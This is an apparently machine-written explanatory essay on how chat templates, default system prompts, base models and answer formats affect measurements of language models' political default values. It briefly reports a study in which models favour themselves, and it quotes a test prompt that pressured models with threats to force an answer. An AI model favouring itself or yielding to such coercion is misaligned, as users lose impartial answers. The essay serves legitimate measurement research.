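# What counts as a neutral context when measuring a language model's default values

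## What is measured, and five things "neutral" can mean

A language model's default values are the value-laden answers and choices it gives when nobody has told it which values to show. People ask language models, the text-producing programs behind ChatGPT and Claude, about taxation, abortion, immigration and other subjects on which people disagree. To find out which side a model's answers favour, researchers have mostly used the methods of opinion research, putting survey questions to the model and scoring the replies. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) reports the results of giving six models from five developers the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 statements with an economic and a social scale. All six models scored on the left, with means between −1.23 and −0.42 on a scale from −2 to +2.

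Such a score describes a model questioned in one particular way. Each statement came with lettered options and an instruction about how to reply, and a scoring rule then turned the letters into numbers. Everything that surrounds the question is part of the elicitation set-up. Testers tend to call the plainest set-up neutral and attribute the result to the model. Whether any set-up is neutral depends partly on how language models work and partly on what "neutral" means, since people use the word for at least five different properties.

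### From a string of text to an answer

Before a model processes text, software splits the text into tokens, which are units from a fixed list, such as common words, fragments of rare words, digits and punctuation marks. Given a string of tokens s, the model computes a probability p(t | s) for every token t that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the string and runs the model again, until it picks a token that marks the end of the reply. Hugging Face's *Messages and Special Tokens* explains that a chat model has no memory of earlier messages, so the software joins all the messages into a single string, which the model processes from the beginning every time. Each answer therefore depends on the whole string, not just the question.

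Researchers who work at this level take care over details that no human respondent would notice. *Population Fidelity* (2026) tests how well models reproduce the opinions of population groups. The original survey used a political scale of 1 to 10, but where the paper takes the model's answer from the next token, it uses 0 to 9 so that each option fits in one digit. The same prompt keeps a space after "Answer:" to preserve how the text splits into tokens.

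Developers build a chat model in two stages. First they train it on a huge body of text to predict the next token, which gives a base model. Then they train it further on text laid out as messages between a user and an assistant, which gives an instruction-tuned model. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that the instruction-tuned model still only continues a string. It behaves like a partner in conversation because of the layout it saw in training, which the chat template reproduces by wrapping each message in special tokens and labels that tell user from assistant. Layouts differ even between models built on the same base model. For example, one model built on Mistral-7B uses markers around the user's message, while another uses a label for each speaker. According to Hugging Face, such models do drastically worse with the wrong markers. Many templates also have a slot at the top for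 a system prompt, where the model's developer or deployer sets its role and rules. Many end with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, because without it a model may carry on writing the user's message.

### One survey item, written out

"The rich are too highly taxed" is one of the 62 statements in the Political Compass Test. Törnberg and Schimmel count agreement with it as a right-wing answer. In their default condition, they add no preamble or system prompt, label the answer options with letters, and ask the model to reply with exactly one letter. Most people would call this asking the question without context.

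Suppose a tester gives the item in this form to SmolLM2, a small open model whose template Hugging Face publishes. The string that reaches the model begins with a system turn containing a sentence the tester never wrote, "You are a helpful AI assistant named SmolLM, trained by Hugging Face". The user's turn contains the statement about the rich, four lettered options from strong agreement (A) to strong disagreement (D), and the request for one letter. Markers open and close each of these turns. The string ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the next token is the answer.

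The system sentence is there because this template inserts one whenever the tester supplies none. The template for Meta's Llama 3.2 fills the same slot with the model's training cutoff date and the current date. A tester who reports "no system prompt" therefore means that they didn't write one, but the template may still have inserted one. When a model runs on a company's servers, the tester sends messages but never sees the finished string.

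Testers decide whether to use the chat template. In the testing program lm-evaluation-harness, it is an optional setting, and according to the program's *Chat Templates*, turning it on also removes the space that the program otherwise puts before the answer. The remaining choices are easier to see, though testers rarely defend them. Someone chose to present a statement for agreement instead of a question, to state the right-wing position, to offer four options with no midpoint and no "don't know", to put agreement first, and not to let the model give reasons.

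Two more choices come after the string. The tester has to turn probabilities into an answer, and there are two common ways. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, took the probabilities of the option letters directly and rescaled them to sum to one, leaving out refusals and every other way the reply might have begun:

P(A) = p(A) / [p(A) + p(B) + p(C) + p(D)]

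If a model puts nine tenths of its probability on opening words such as "As" or "There", this figure describes the remaining tenth.

The other way is to let the model write and record its answers. The same model and string can then give different scores depending on the temperature T, a setting that raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales. At T = 1 the software draws tokens in the model's own proportions; lower values favour the most likely token, and at T = 0 the software always picks it. Suppose the probabilities for the tax item are 0.02 for A, 0.08 for B, 0.50 for C and 0.40 for D (these numbers are invented). Törnberg and Schimmel score the letters of a right-wing item as +2, +1, −1 and −2, so the average over many draws at T = 1 would be about −1.18. At T = 0 the answer is always C and the score is −1. At T = 0.2 the software draws C about three-quarters of the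 time and D almost all the rest, for an average of about −1.25.

In practice, sampling seems to cause only modest problems for questions of this kind. Törnberg and Schimmel ran 500 opinion questions from the Pew Research Center four times at T = 1, and models typically returned the same letter all four times. Their conclusions also held in a run at T = 0. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026), which measures cultural values in a system called JEV, found that the same option ranked first in all 30 repeated calls for 83 to 89% of prompts. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, report much less consistency. At T = 0.2, more than half of their test queries drew inconsistent answers from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 over five runs. But the task there was to guess the emoji that goes with a tweet, so the result is only weak evidence of how consistently a model picks one of four lettered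 responses to a statement on tax. Anyone can check this for their own items by asking each one several times.

### Default values, and who wants them measured

Researchers disagree about what a default is. Santurkar and colleagues define it as the distribution of answers a model gives to a survey question with no added context. They do not regard models as having opinions of their own, and they think the answers reflect the people who shaped the model. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) uses much the same definition, which it calls "vanilla": the survey question with no description of a person. Zhang and colleagues instead define a model's values as a latent and stable preference structure that shows in its judgments across diverse contexts. To look for this structure, they put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models.

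The first definition makes the answer to the bare question the default by stipulation. The second treats that answer as one reading among many and does not count a preference as a value if it vanishes when the context changes. The second definition still needs a baseline, though. Zhang and colleagues write the expressed value as v = C(P, E), where P stands for the model's trained weights, E for the context in the prompt and C for the reasoning that combines them. The formula requires some E to produce v, and they measure how far a context shifts a model's values from a neutral baseline. The plain definition at the start of this section, answers given when nobody has said which values to show, leaves open whether anything stable lies behind those answers.

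Developers measure defaults because they have made promises about them. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) commits the company to keeping ChatGPT "objective by default, with the user in control" and describes a test of about 500 prompts for tracking progress. Outside auditors want to know what the models tell the public. Before the Swedish election of 2026, researchers had six models carry out 77 kinds of writing task on 107 political issues and compared about 148,000 texts with the parties' positions. According to Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), the texts favoured no single party and mostly fell near the middle of Swedish politics, with xAI's Grok as the exception.

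The US government has also become involved, both as a buyer and as a regulator. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, directs federal agencies to write "ideological neutrality" into their contracts for language models, and lets them ask vendors for the results and methods of bias tests. A Department of Energy letter (2026) applies the requirement to that department's purchasing. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has sought comment on a proposed policy under which a company that distorts its system's outputs for undisclosed ideological ends could be deceiving consumers. Proving distortion would probably require some account of what the undistorted output would have been.

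The last group of researchers uses models as stand-ins for survey respondents. They describe a person to the model and collect the answers that such a person might give, so they accept slanted answers if the slant matches that person's. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) tests the practice on 100 questions from the World Values Survey, which records 17 attributes of each respondent, and 100 from the American National Election Studies, which records 11. No such list describes a whole person, and the model's defaults presumably fill the gaps. Those defaults can resemble the answers of a particular nationality. When JEV answered with no persona, *Calibrated to Whom?* placed it at 0.08 on a line from its own American personas (0) to its own Saudi ones (1), and at 0.06 when the language was Arabic.

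### Five senses of "neutral"

All of these people need a set-up that adds nothing of its own to the result, but they do not all mean the same thing by that. Giving each meaning a test that a set-up could fail makes the differences clear.

| Sense | What the set-up must be like | Observation that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | It contains nothing beyond the question | The finished string holds other text |
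| Inert | Its details can change while the answer stays put | Changing one detail moves the answer further than repeating the question does |
| Balanced | It gives no cue in favour of one answer | Turning the statement or the options round changes the position the model ends up with |
| Typical | It resembles the way people really use the model | A sample of real requests contains little that looks like it |
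| Designated | Testers have chosen it as the reference point and report it as such | A second team cannot rebuild the string and the scoring from the report |

Most testers seem to use "neutral" to mean empty, but a strictly empty context is useless because it produces no answer to score. A base model given only "The rich are too highly taxed" will continue the text, perhaps with the rest of a newspaper column or a rebuttal. To get an answer, the tester must add options, a request, or at least the word "Answer:". "No context" therefore means only the context needed to get a reply, and testers differ on what that includes. Santurkar and colleagues count lettered options as part of the question. The template also adds a sentence about a helpful assistant, which no one has classified as either question or context.

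Inertness is always relative to a list of changes. Santurkar and colleagues repeated their analysis with other prompt templates and with the options in a different order, and Törnberg and Schimmel repeated theirs at two temperatures. The tax item might pass all of these checks and still fail another. It would probably fail if the asker stated a political identity, because the answers of all six models moved to the right when Törnberg and Schimmel preceded each question with a sentence in which the asker claims to be a conservative Republican. Their default prompt is therefore not inert, although it is about as empty as a chat set-up gets. A set-up can also be inert without being neutral. If a system prompt tells the model that it is a libertarian economist who never wavers, its answer on taxing the rich may well survive any rewording of the statement.

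We can partly judge whether the item is balanced by reading it. The statement presents one complaint about taxes and invites agreement. A respondent who tends to agree with statements will agree with this one, and would agree just as readily that the rich are taxed too little. The whole questionnaire has a similar tilt. Törnberg and Schimmel count 36 statements where agreement is right-wing, 20 where it is left-wing and 6 that are neither, so a respondent who mildly agrees with everything scores (36 − 20)/62, or about +0.26, to the right. The six models leaned left despite this, which makes their result harder to dismiss. A Pew survey handled the subject more evenly by letting people say that tax rates on household income over $400,000 should go up, go down or stay as they are (Cerda 2025, *Most Americans continue to favor raising taxes on corporations, higher-income households*). A prompt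 could go further and set out the best case for each side, at equal length, before asking, which would make it balanced but very far from empty.

Törnberg and Schimmel argue that the bare survey format itself suggests who is asking and what that person hopes to hear. If they are right, a prompt can look balanced to its author and still carry this cue for the model, and paraphrasing the prompt within the same format would not expose it.

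OpenAI rejects the Political Compass as atypical because multiple-choice questions cover only a small part of everyday use. Someone who cares about taxes on the rich is more likely to want an explanation, an essay or a letter to a politician. But a request for a letter against a wealth tax is one-sided, so a test that copies real use will include some slant. It is hard for outsiders to say how much. OpenAI can check against its own traffic, and reports that neutral or slightly slanted prompts reflect the typical use it sees. The Swedish study had to rely on invented tasks similar to those people might set, so how closely they resemble real use is a matter of judgment.

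Calling a context neutral because it is the designated reference point makes the smallest claim. The choice is a convention, like measuring heights on a map from sea level. Törnberg and Schimmel's default condition would serve, since they publish the preambles, models, temperature and scoring, and describe the absence of a preamble as the norm in earlier audits. Such a reference point lets people compare two models, or one model with its successor, but it doesn't show what a model does in other contexts. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) found that the bare question behaves as one distinct context among others and does not sit at their average. A report that omits whether the chat template was on fails to meet even this definition of neutral, because readers can't tell which reference point its number depends on.

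### A neutral context and a neutral answer

People also call an answer neutral when it takes no side, whether or not the context was neutral. A user might ask a slanted question, such as why we keep punishing success by taxing the rich, and the model may still set out the cases for lower and higher rates without choosing between them. Another user might ask an even-handed question, such as whether tax rates on income over $400,000 should go up, go down or stay the same, and the model might reply that they should go up.

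OpenAI built its test around the first possibility. It wrote five prompts for each of 100 topics, ranging from charged liberal through neutral to charged conservative. OpenAI holds that a model's tone may vary across these prompts but its objectivity should not. Another model grades each reply from 0 to 1 for faults such as one-sided coverage or political opinions presented as the model's own. OpenAI found its models close to objective on neutral and slightly slanted prompts and moderately biased on charged ones, with charged liberal prompts producing more bias than charged conservative ones. The standard is strict enough that even OpenAI's own reference answers score above zero.

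*Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the second possibility. Its bland baseline prompt consists of the system message "You are having a conversation" and an instruction to generate a short response. The replies still leaned slightly towards some values, especially universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) and stimulation (a taste for novelty), while conformity and self-direction appeared less. People who measure default values are looking for this kind of lean, and they want a neutral context so that they can attribute it to the model.

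An instruction to be neutral therefore spoils the measurement, even if it improves the reply. The Stanford Graduate School of Business describes work by the political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors in which users overwhelmingly saw a left-wing slant in some of the most popular models. In the same work, a small change to the prompt led many models to take a more neutral stance that more users trusted. That is useful to a company that wants trusted products, but it measures what a model does when told which values to show.

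It is also unclear what a neutral answer on taxing the rich would be. In the survey Cerda reports, 58% of Americans wanted rates on high incomes raised, 19% wanted them lowered, and 21% chose the middle option of keeping them the same. Santurkar and colleagues would compare the model with the public by measuring how far one set of answers must shift along the scale to match the other, with 1 a perfect match and 0 the worst possible. On Cerda's figures, a model that always answers "raise" scores about 0.70, and one that always answers "keep them the same" scores about 0.61. "Raise" is therefore more representative of the public, even though it sounds partisan and only 43% of Republicans support it, compared with 74% of Democrats. Refusing to answer doesn't avoid the problem either. OpenAI treats a refusal without good reason as a form of bias, and Santurkar and colleagues hold that a refusal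 encodes an opinion like any other response.

The American procurement rules mix the two kinds of neutrality. Vought demands neutral outputs, but exempts partisan judgments that are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". A paragraph in favour of tax cuts for the rich is therefore acceptable in an opinion piece the user requested, but may breach the rules if the user only asked how the tax works. An agency applying the rules must decide which prompts ask for a judgment. Vought doesn't define them, and the closest guidance is a suggestion that vendors might test pairs of prompts on political topics. The standard audit item requires a choice between four letters, all of which take a position on whether the rich pay too much, so a vendor could fairly reply that the tester had prompted the judgment.

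## Removing the system prompt and the chat template

Testers who want an empty context usually remove text until they think only the question is left. They first drop any description of a person, then the system prompt, and a few also drop the chat template. Published studies stop at different points and call the result neutral, default or baseline.

### What studies call the neutral condition

Törnberg and Schimmel's prompt contains only the survey item, its lettered options and the request for one letter. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, compare the values a model endorses with the values in the advice it then gives. Their neutral condition presents the model as "a generic assistant with minimal framing". Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, measured how far six models in their default configuration change people's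 political views. They gave each model a one-line system prompt: "Do not disclose your specific model name or company." This was to avoid contamination, since participants who knew the model or company might have reacted to the brand.

Other baselines assign the model a role. In *Exploring the Manifestation of Schwartz's Basic Human Values in Large Language Models*, Hyland, Newsham and Prince tell GPT-4o mini that its designers gave it the personality of "a neutral individual", and have it rate how well each item of a values questionnaire fits that personality. The ratings describe whatever the model associates with a neutral individual, who might be a moderate or someone bland. For an earlier baseline in the same paper, they ask how well each item fits the personality that the model's creators wanted it to have. That question is about the developer's intentions, so a model could answer it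 correctly without sharing those values.

Some survey studies use a prompt without a persona as their baseline. In *Do Androids Dream of Unseen Puppeteers?* (2025), which looks for conspiratorial tendencies in models, this prompt begins "Predict an answer to the given survey items" but doesn't specify whose answer to predict. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) compares prompts that describe a person with a "vanilla" prompt, which tells the model to answer a World Values Survey question. Only the prompts that describe a person contain the sentence "You are a survey respondent", so a difference in answers could come from the description or from the respondent's role. Naming the survey may also affect the answers. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reminded models that they were completing a political test, and most runs moved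 slightly towards the centre.

So depending on the baseline, the model has to give its own answer, answer as a neutral person would, say what its developer wants or guess how an unnamed respondent would answer. *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) uses two baselines in one experiment, one with a profile of the user and one without, and describes both as showing the model's default behaviour.

Rakshit and colleagues tested whether changing the prompt affects one step of their method, in which the model rates ten values as ones to encourage or discourage when advising a user. They tried three framings on 50 scenarios: the generic assistant, an advisor, and a version in which the model imagines itself in the situation. They also varied the definitions of the values and the rating scale. Within each framing, between 92% and 94% of ratings matched the most common one, and the figure was 92%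 when all three framings were pooled. The framing therefore made little difference, but every version gave the model some role, so the test doesn't cover prompts without one.

Hyland and colleagues found larger effects from the other questions on the questionnaire, which testers seldom count as context. On a six-point scale, the average score for societal security was 1.71 when they sent each item in a separate call, which gives the model the least context. The average was 2.79 when they sent all 57 items in one prompt and 4.28 when they asked the items one after another in a single conversation.

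They also report that separate calls produced no reliable value scales, and conclude that a model needs some surrounding context to reason coherently about values. Their evidence doesn't support this conclusion because they used Cronbach's alpha, which measures whether answers to related items rise and fall together from one run to the next. Separate calls share nothing that could make one answer rise with another, so alpha would be close to zero even if the model's average answers were perfectly consistent with each other.

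A question also has to be written in some language. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write passages that argued for, argued against or stayed neutral on 14 topics in 16 languages. The neutral passages fell at different points between the two sides, and language explained about five times as much of the systematic variation in their position as the choice of model did.

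### System prompts nobody wrote

*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) states a common assumption about baselines, that a model with no assigned persona "responds as itself". However, many chat models' templates, including SmolLM2's, supply a description of the model when the tester doesn't.

Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us* quotes the default system prompt of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series: "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant." In ordinary conversations, the template code published on Hugging Face for a model derived from Qwen2.5 inserts this default unless the first message is a system message. A tester can remove the default text by sending an empty system message, but the prompt will still contain an empty system turn.

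According to Qwen's documentation, the models have had no default system message since Qwen3. If a tester compares the politics of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 by running the same script on both without writing a system prompt, only Qwen2.5 receives a default message about who made it and what it is for. The tester would still report "no system prompt" for both models.

The inserted sentence probably matters little for the tax item in the previous section, but it could matter more for a question about regulating AI companies. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) uses very similar sentences to give models true or false information about their name and maker, then tests whether they favour themselves. Adding "you should be neutral" to these sentences did very little to reduce the bias. With an open model, a tester can check what is in the prompt by printing the finished string before the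 model runs.

### The same model with and without its template

Removing the whole template is a bigger change because it also removes the markers that separate the user from the assistant. Maczan (2026), in *As a Language Model*, measured how this affects the way models describe themselves. The experiment compared eight base models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families, with up to 9 billion parameters, to their instruction-tuned versions. Maczan ran the base models on plain text, and the tuned models both on plain text and with their chat templates.

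Ten of the prompts invited the model to talk about itself, for example by describing what happens computationally as it writes its response. Each model answered each prompt ten times in each condition. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, marked whether each reply contained a disclaimer such as "I'm just a language model", and whether it claimed an inner life with phrases such as "I feel". Its marks for disclaimers matched a human's on all 87 replies in a sample.

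| Condition | Replies with a disclaimer | Replies with "I feel" language |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, plain text | 12% | 5.5% |
| Instruction-tuned model, plain text | 36% | 15% |
| Instruction-tuned model, chat template | 53% | 1% |

In all eight tuned models, the template raised the rate of disclaimers and lowered the rate of "I feel" language. The 17-point difference in disclaimers comes entirely from the input, because the weights were the same with and without the template. Even without the template, the tuned models' disclaimer rate was 24 points higher than the base models', so further training had put much of the tendency to disclaim into the weights.

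Tuned models used "I feel" language most often when they had no chat template, at nearly three times the base models' rate. Removing the template from a tuned model therefore produces behaviour found in neither its base model nor the assistant that people use.

For the three Qwen2.5 models in the experiment, the standard template also adds the sentence about a helpful assistant, so the comparison may mix the effect of the markers with that of the sentence. But the sentence can't explain the overall result, because the template raised the disclaimer rate by 12 points for the largest Qwen model, compared with 19 for the largest Llama and 23 for Gemma.

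Maczan then examined these three models' activations, the lists of numbers a model computes at each layer as it processes text. Maczan took the average activations at a middle layer when a model was disclaiming and subtracted the average when it was not. The result is a direction that a researcher can add to the activations to push the model towards disclaiming, or subtract to push it away.

Without the template, adding this direction, scaled by two, at every generated token raised the disclaimer rate to 50% in Qwen, 53% in Llama and 75% in Gemma. With the template and no added direction, the rates were 40%, 52% and 75%. Adding this one direction therefore produced disclaimers at least as often as the template did. Subtracting the direction while the template was on lowered the rate by about 16 percentage points on average. These results suggest that the template adjusts a tendency the tuned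 model already has, though they don't prove that it works through the same mechanism as the added direction.

The control experiment leaves some doubt about the Qwen result. Subtracting a random direction of the same size had little effect on Llama or Gemma, but it cut Qwen's disclaimers by 25 points, while subtracting the real direction cut them by 10. Maczan has no confirmed explanation for this.

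It is unclear how far the finding extends to political and moral values. Developers have a reason to train assistants not to claim feelings, so disclaimers may depend unusually strongly on signs that an assistant is speaking. An opinion on taxes might depend much less on those signs. The models were also far smaller than the ones most people use, and the main result rests on ten prompts. But the experiment would be easy to adapt, since anyone with an open model and its base version could run the 62 statements of the Political Compass under the same three conditions.

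### Removing the question too

*What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (Kwon and Zou, 2026) removed the question as well as the template. In the study, 16 open models continued short openings with no topic, such as "Actually," or a punctuation mark. The 36 openings covered six styles, and each model produced 16,000 texts. Another model labelled the texts by topic.

The four model families had distinct habits:

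- GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open family, wrote about programming in 27.1% of texts and mathematics in 24.6%.
- Llama wrote the least technical material. Literature made up 9.1% of its texts, psychology 7.6% and philosophy 6.7%.
- DeepSeek wrote about religion in 4.6% of texts, compared with 2.6% for Qwen, 1.9% for Llama and less than 0.05% for GPT-OSS.
- Qwen often wrote multiple-choice exam questions, complete with answers to choose from.

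This set-up is about as close to empty as a usable one can get, but the openings still influenced what the models wrote, even though they had no stated topic. Article-style phrases such as "This article presents," led to more medicine and biology. Punctuation and conversational phrases led to more mathematics and programming.

To test the effect of the chat template, Kwon and Zou asked 14 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. With the templates on, most answers compared time to a river or a weaver. Without them, the answers were more varied and also compared it to a mirror, an architect, a currency or a shadow. If the template narrows opinions in the same way, removing it would spread a model's answers over more of the response scale. The average score could then change even if the most common answer stayed the same. One prompt about metaphors is weak evidence for this, but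 testers could check it by publishing the full distribution of answers with and without the template.

A model's habit of writing about a topic is also different from its values. We can't infer from DeepSeek's religious texts whether it views religion as good for people, and a model that wrote constantly about taxes might have no consistent view of them. Kwon and Zou similarly distinguish habits from abilities. GPT-OSS almost never wrote about law, but it doesn't necessarily do worse than other models on legal tests.

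### Does the base model show the real values?

Together AI's *What do LLMs think when you don't tell them what to think* (2026), a summary of the same study, argues that a chat template forces a model into an assistant persona and so hides its natural behaviour. It presents generation without a template as a glimpse of the model "before alignment and prompting take over".

Removing the template takes away the prompting, but the effects of alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developer wants, remain in the weights. Without a template, Maczan's tuned models still disclaimed three times as often as their base models. Assistant-like phrases also appeared in Kwon and Zou's texts. The model got stuck repeating a phrase in 6.8% of the texts, and over a quarter of these repetitive texts from Qwen and GPT-OSS included polite formulas such as "feel free to" or "let me know".

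The argument is stronger for base models, which have had no such training. On this view, a model gets most of its knowledge and dispositions from the huge body of text it learns to predict. Assistant training comes late, uses far less data and mainly teaches the model which of these to show, so anyone who wants to know a model's real values should question it before then.

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) compares open models with the text they were trained on. Left-leaning documents were between 1.66 and 6.29 times as common as right-leaning ones, depending on the dataset, and this skew correlated strongly with the political positions of most of the base models. The political lean of a chat model may therefore predate its training as an assistant.

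*Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), which tested models on politicians' social media posts, found that tuned models gave neutral responses much more often than their base versions. The share rose from 3.1% to 22.1% for Gemma, from 0% to 11.4% for Llama and from 5.1% to 16.2% for Qwen. Tuning may teach a model not to express its opinions. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) warn that values added this late in training can be "a thin overlay", and note that further training can wear them away.

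One objection to removing the chat template is that models behave oddly on input they were not trained for. A tuned model without its template may produce "I feel" language and repeated phrases because the layout is unfamiliar, so this output is poor evidence of the model's real self. The objection does not apply to a base model given ordinary text, because it was trained on such text.

A survey question presented as ordinary text seldom gets an answer, so testers add a scaffold. A common one puts "User:" before the question and "Assistant:" before the space for the answer. These labels are still a template. They do the same job as the special tokens, and some tuned models use labels of this kind in their official layout. A base model that continues such a string is predicting what an assistant would say. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) gave the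 Llama and OLMo base models the same user and assistant tags as the tuned versions. This keeps the wording constant, but it gives the base models a layout designed for the tuned ones.

Even with a scaffold, a base model may write another question or a remark about the survey after "Assistant:" instead of choosing one of the options. A tester who reads only the probabilities of the option letters would still get a score. If a model answered "no" to every statement, the tester could mistake that habit for a political position.

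Some base models do better than this. *Whose Side Are You On?* found that, excluding neutral and unsure responses, the base version of Gemma was about as consistent across prompts (67.8%) as the tuned version (68.2%). Before drawing conclusions from a base model's answers, a tester should check that the answers change when the statement is reversed.

Even a base model that gives varied and consistent answers may not have a single set of values. Minder and colleagues build on a theory called the persona selection model, which holds that a base model learns to imitate the many kinds of people who wrote its training text, and that later training assembles the assistant from these personas. If so, a base model's answer to "The rich are too highly taxed" depends on whose writing the surrounding text resembles. The model could give opposite answers when continuing a trade union newsletter and an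 investors' newsletter, and neither answer would be its real opinion.

An experiment by the same researchers suggests how the two stages of training combine. They trained models with 3 billion parameters, using short first-person comments that reflected a written set of values. They added these comments to about a tenth of the documents, from the beginning for some models, only near the end of this first stage for others, and not at all for the rest. They then trained all the models as assistants in the same way.

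In moral dilemmas, the models trained on the comments from the beginning ranked truthfulness and justice highest. The others, including those trained on the comments only near the end, ranked learning and creativity highest. Early text can evidently shape an assistant's values. But the researchers measured those values in finished assistants, and early exposure helped less when later training didn't match the persona in the comments.

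A base model can help explain where an assistant's leanings came from, but its answers are a poor substitute for the assistant's own. Later training affects which early influences survive, and people who consult the assistant get the result of both stages of training.

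## Answer formats: rating scales, forced choices and free text

After settling the system prompt and the template, a tester must also choose an answer format. In response to "The rich are too highly taxed", a model could pick one of four letters, rate its agreement from 1 to 5, or write a paragraph. In experiments since 2023, changing the format has changed whether a model takes a side, which side it takes, and which of several models looks the most biased.

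### How a reply becomes a score

Testers can read the probabilities the model assigns to the option letters, which is known as first-token scoring, or they can search its written answer for a label. They can also let the model write freely and have another model, known as a judge, decide what position the text takes.

First-token scoring is cheap because a single run of the model covers every option, but it can miss refusals. Where a survey question had a "Refused" option, Santurkar and colleagues calculated the refusal rate from the probability of that option's letter, which is E in this example:

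P(refusal) = p(E) / [p(A) + p(B) + p(C) + p(D) + p(E)]

The formula doesn't count written refusals, such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions", so a model's measured refusal rate could be close to zero even if the model refuses whenever it can answer in free text.

Searching the text of a reply can show that the model didn't choose a listed option, as long as the tester lets it write such a reply. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) accepted a reply if it mentioned exactly one of the options, and rejected it if it began with a phrase such as "I'm sorry". Other testers use constrained generation, in which the software blocks any token that wouldn't lead to a listed answer. When each answer is a single token and the temperature is zero, this method returns the permitted answer with the highest probability, as first-token scoring does. Neither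 method can show that the model would have written something else if it could answer freely.

A judge model can classify whole paragraphs, but its labels need checking. Röttger and colleagues had GPT-4 label free replies as agreeing, disagreeing or neither. Its labels matched human labels on 99 of 100 replies from one model and all 100 from another. But the prompts had demanded a clear stance, which probably made the replies easy to label. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) compared three judges using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Overall, alpha for each pair of judges was between 0.80 and 0.92. On the Russia-Ukraine war, agreement fell to 0.60 for prompts built from templates and 0.72 for prompts written by a language model. A stance score on that war may therefore depend partly on the choice of judge. The paper leaves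 the causes of the lower agreement to future work.

A judge also has to work out what a free reply is about. A model might praise a politician but reject their tax plan. *Whose Side Are You On?* counts the stance towards the policy. In its check, models had evaluated an action or policy in 83 cases and a person, group or other entity in seven. Listed options avoid this problem because the tester decides in advance what the answer refers to.

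### From opinion polls to the Political Compass

Santurkar and colleagues made the survey method popular with OpinionQA, a dataset of 1,498 questions from 15 Pew polls. They chose polls because experts had already picked the topics and tested the wording, thousands of Americans had answered, and multiple-choice questions fit easily into a prompt. They compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with the US public. On most topics, the models' answers matched the public's about as well as Democrats' answers match Republicans' on climate change. Models trained further on human feedback matched the public even less well and moved closer to liberal, educated and wealthy Americans. One of them, text-davinci-003, gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%.

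Later in 2023, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner challenged the method in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*. They gave models the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey and found that the answers depended on how the options were labelled and ordered. For example, models tended to favour whichever option was labelled A. When the researchers randomised the order to cancel out these biases, the answers were close to random.

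Some models may appear to resemble people only because they answer at random. Random answers spread evenly over the options, and an even spread is never very far from any group's opinions. Santurkar and colleagues' figures fit this explanation. Ada, an early base model and one of the smallest of the nine, matched every American ideological group from very conservative to very liberal better than any other model did, which seems unlikely to reflect a better understanding of all those groups.

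Röttger and colleagues found 12 earlier studies that had given the Political Compass Test to language models. Ten of these used prompts meant to make the model pick exactly one of the test's four options. Some testers defended this as a way to reveal a model's true leanings, and one said it gave the model "the freedom to manifest its inherent biases". Only three of the 12 studies tested robustness in any way beyond repeating the same prompt. In one of them, GPT-3.5 looked substantially more centrist when the researchers negated the statements.

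To find out how forcing a choice affects answers, Röttger and colleagues gave the test to ten models in January 2024, at a temperature of zero. They listed the four options but did not tell the models to choose one. Three of the four GPT models gave no valid answers, and the fourth gave only one valid answer. The two models that gave the most valid answers, both versions of Mistral 7B, did so for only 76% and 71% of the statements.

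The researchers read 100 of the invalid replies. In 95% of them, the model stressed that it could not express an opinion, but only 6% were outright refusals. In 63% the model argued for both sides, and in 22% for one side. A forced choice therefore often replaces a discussion of the issue with a letter. This is a serious loss for a study of default values, because many of these models set out both sides by default.

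Röttger and colleagues also tried four ways of forcing an answer. The mildest was "Only answer with the label", and the strongest added that otherwise the tester would lose their job and their grandmother would die. The GPT-4 models gave few or no valid answers under any of the instructions, while the GPT-3.5 models gave valid answers at least 80.6% of the time. The Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but not the ones with threats. The experiment counted valid answers and did not compare their political content. Still, the choice of instruction could change a ranking of models by changing which models give valid answers.

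In the last experiment, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B wrote blog posts, opinion pieces and similar texts about the same statements. The instructions still required them to agree or disagree clearly. Röttger and colleagues used ten versions of the prompt in each format and compared the majority positions. GPT-3.5 switched from agreeing in multiple choice to disagreeing in free text on 19 of the 62 statements, and Mistral did so on 23. Neither model switched from disagreement to agreement on any statement.

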